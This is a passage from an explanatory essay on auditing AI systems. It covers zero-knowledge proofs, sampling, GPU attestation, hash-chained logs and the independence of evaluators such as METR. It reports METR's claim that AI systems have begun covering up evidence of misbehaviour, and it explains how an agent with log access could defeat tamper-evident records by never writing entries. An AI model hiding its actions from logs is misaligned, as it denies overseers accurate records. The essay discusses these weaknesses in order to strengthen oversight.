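Here C is the circuit, x is the public input and y is the public output. The secret w could be the model's weights. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are hard to express using only addition and multiplication. For those steps, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.

Suppose a regulator has approved a bank's loan-scoring model and wants to know that the bank really uses it. The model gives 3 points per thousand euros of monthly income and 5 points per year in the applicant's job, and it approves anyone with at least 30 points. The check would have three steps:

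- On the day of approval, the bank publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights 3 and 5 and a random number. The code hides the weights, but the bank can't later claim that it stands for different ones.
- An applicant earns €4,000 a month and has four years in her job, so she scores 12 + 20 = 32. The bank approves her and generates a proof that the weights behind the commitment give her at least 30 points.
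- The auditor checks the proof against the commitment and learns only that the approved model accepted her.

The bank should keep the score itself secret, because anyone with two applicants' details and scores could usually work out both weights with simple algebra. Real models have far more weights, but publishing exact outputs can still reveal information.

The bank could not produce a valid proof if it secretly used a weight of 2 for income in poorer districts, but every proof would still be valid if the approved weights were themselves discriminatory. The proof also does not verify the income the bank enters, and it can't reveal applicants whom a branch manager turned away before their details reached the model.

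The other difficulty is the computing time that proofs require. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving one run for each of the refund agent's 1,000 daily decisions could take 250 hours of computing a day. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that their own software for coordinating such proofs added a small and stable overhead, but that is separate from the computation needed for the proofs themselves. They conclude that full zero-knowledge auditing suits occasional audits on request.

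Proving only a random share of cases takes less computation than proving them all. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe IMMACULATE, which generates full proofs for sampled requests and ties the rest to a tamper-evident record. Like OpenAI's random sampling of unflagged activity, this works best against problems that persist. With 1% sampling, an auditor would have a 95% chance of catching a company that switched models in 300 cases, but less than a 10% chance if it switched in ten. The company must commit to its records before it learns which cases the auditor will sample.

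Attested hardware is faster. The processor runs the system inside a protected area, calculates a code from the software it has loaded, and signs that code with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An auditor then checks that the code matches the approved version's. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an overhead below 7% for most typical language-model queries. That is low enough for continuous use, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

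Neither technique can show that a company chose the right check. The retailer could attest its refund agent's operation continuously and still not detect that the agent was reading the old policy file, unless the attestation covered that file. Even then, the attestation would prove only which file the agent had used, and someone would still have to notice that the return period was wrong.

### The records that an audit needs

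An auditor with full access can still fail if the company never recorded the relevant events. Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026) summarises an opinion article from MIT Technology Review about a study of the four most widely used software frameworks for building agents. The researchers reportedly found that the frameworks lacked persistent agent identifiers and records of who had approved which tasks. The summary does not name the frameworks or describe how the researchers tested them, and AI agents wrote it without human review before publication. It is therefore not firm evidence about any particular product, though it does give companies a reason to check their own software.

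If the retailer's software gives the agent a new identifier for every conversation, an auditor can trace one refund but can't easily tell whether the same agent approved 40 doubtful refunds over a month. The article compares this to a bank with a thousand employees whose badges change every day. And if a supervisor's approval isn't recorded, the auditor can't tell whether a person made a mistake or the agent acted alone.

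The article proposes two logs. One would record events, including the agent's identity, human interventions, and changes to its permissions or memory. The other would record the agent's reasoning and its confidence in each action. The event log is easier to verify because an approval either happened or didn't, whereas a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. A lasting identifier for the agent can also help someone trace the customer or employee who uses it, so the article calls for an identifier that protects privacy.

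Common formats would help auditors combine logs from different suppliers. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software monitoring, records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it. All spans from one request share a trace number. If the retailer's chat software, order database and payment service all passed on that number, an auditor could reconstruct a refund without guessing which records belonged together.

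The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. A hash chain, the usual basis for tamper-evident records, gives each entry a code calculated from its content and the previous entry's code:

code_i = H(code_{i−1}, entry_i)

H is a function that produces a completely different result if its input changes at all. If someone alters entry 40, its code and all later codes no longer match. A company could hide a change by recalculating the whole chain, so it should send the latest code to an outsider regularly, perhaps every hour. It could then falsify only the entries made since it last sent a code without being detected.

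METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An agent that can write to the log, or stop the logging program, could defeat the hash chain by never creating an entry for what it did.

The best way to detect missing entries in a log is to compare it with an independent record. If the retailer's log shows 997 refunds and the payment service's shows 1,000, the auditor knows that three are missing from the retailer's log and can ask for their details. This works well for payments because a second company records them. No outside company records when an agent reads a confidential file, so an auditor would have to rely on a separate internal record that the agent can't alter, such as the storage system's.

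### Whether the auditors are independent

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

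METR's finances are a better argument for its independence. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR raised 71 million dollars from donors in six months and takes no money from the companies it evaluates or their employees. It does, however, use the companies' models for free. Its criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports also count in its favour, although outsiders can't see any criticism it decided not to publish. The people best able to spot a misleading evaluation have often worked at one of these companies, so a strict ban on past ties would exclude much of the available expertise.

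Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

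Even an auditor with no financial ties needs the company's permission to enter. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them after an unwelcome report. A public body that assigned evaluators to companies would remove much of this problem, if it could recruit people with the necessary skills.

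### Secrecy, liability and timing

Companies have reasons for secrecy. Evaluators may work with several competitors, and METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026. Anthropic limits the risk of leaks by keeping the embedded team's work from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. The hardest cases are those in which the evidence the public needs is also a trade secret. For example, a description of how AI has sped up Anthropic's research would help the public judge the risk from AI, but it would also help other developers catch up.

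Cotra (2026) makes the best case for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In accounting, readers can trust a short audit opinion because the profession agrees on the methods behind it. Until AI evaluators have such methods, other researchers need to see the evidence so they can dispute it and develop standards. This argument is strongest for loss of control. For narrower questions, such as whether an agent shipped goods before payment, the criteria are already clear and a confidential audit could be quite reliable.

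The same lack of standards makes it hard to decide whether auditors should be liable for their mistakes. Liability would give auditors more reason to look thoroughly for faults, and people harmed by a system they approved may have nobody else to sue. But courts usually judge negligence against accepted practice, and AI auditing has few accepted practices. Auditors facing large claims might also restrict their work to trivial questions, and small nonprofits might stop auditing. A reasonable compromise would make auditors liable for false statements about what they did, such as claiming to have read transcripts they never opened, but not for honest predictions that turn out wrong.

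Auditors and companies also have to choose between yearly and continuous audits. A yearly audit has a fixed scope, so readers can compare results from one year to the next, and auditors have time to check their findings. However, AI companies replace their models quickly. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July 113 days after that date. By then, it had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before that model's release in September. Verma and colleagues also warn that if an external audit happens only after deployment, harm can spread before anyone corrects the fault.

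An embedded team can ask about an alert on the day it happens, while the logs still exist and staff remember why they ignored it. But after a year, its members may begin to see problems as their hosts do. Financial regulators have faced the same difficulty, and US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to rotate off after five years. AI companies could keep a permanent team of outsiders and replace its members at intervals, but they would have to repeatedly train newcomers on systems that few people outside the company know.
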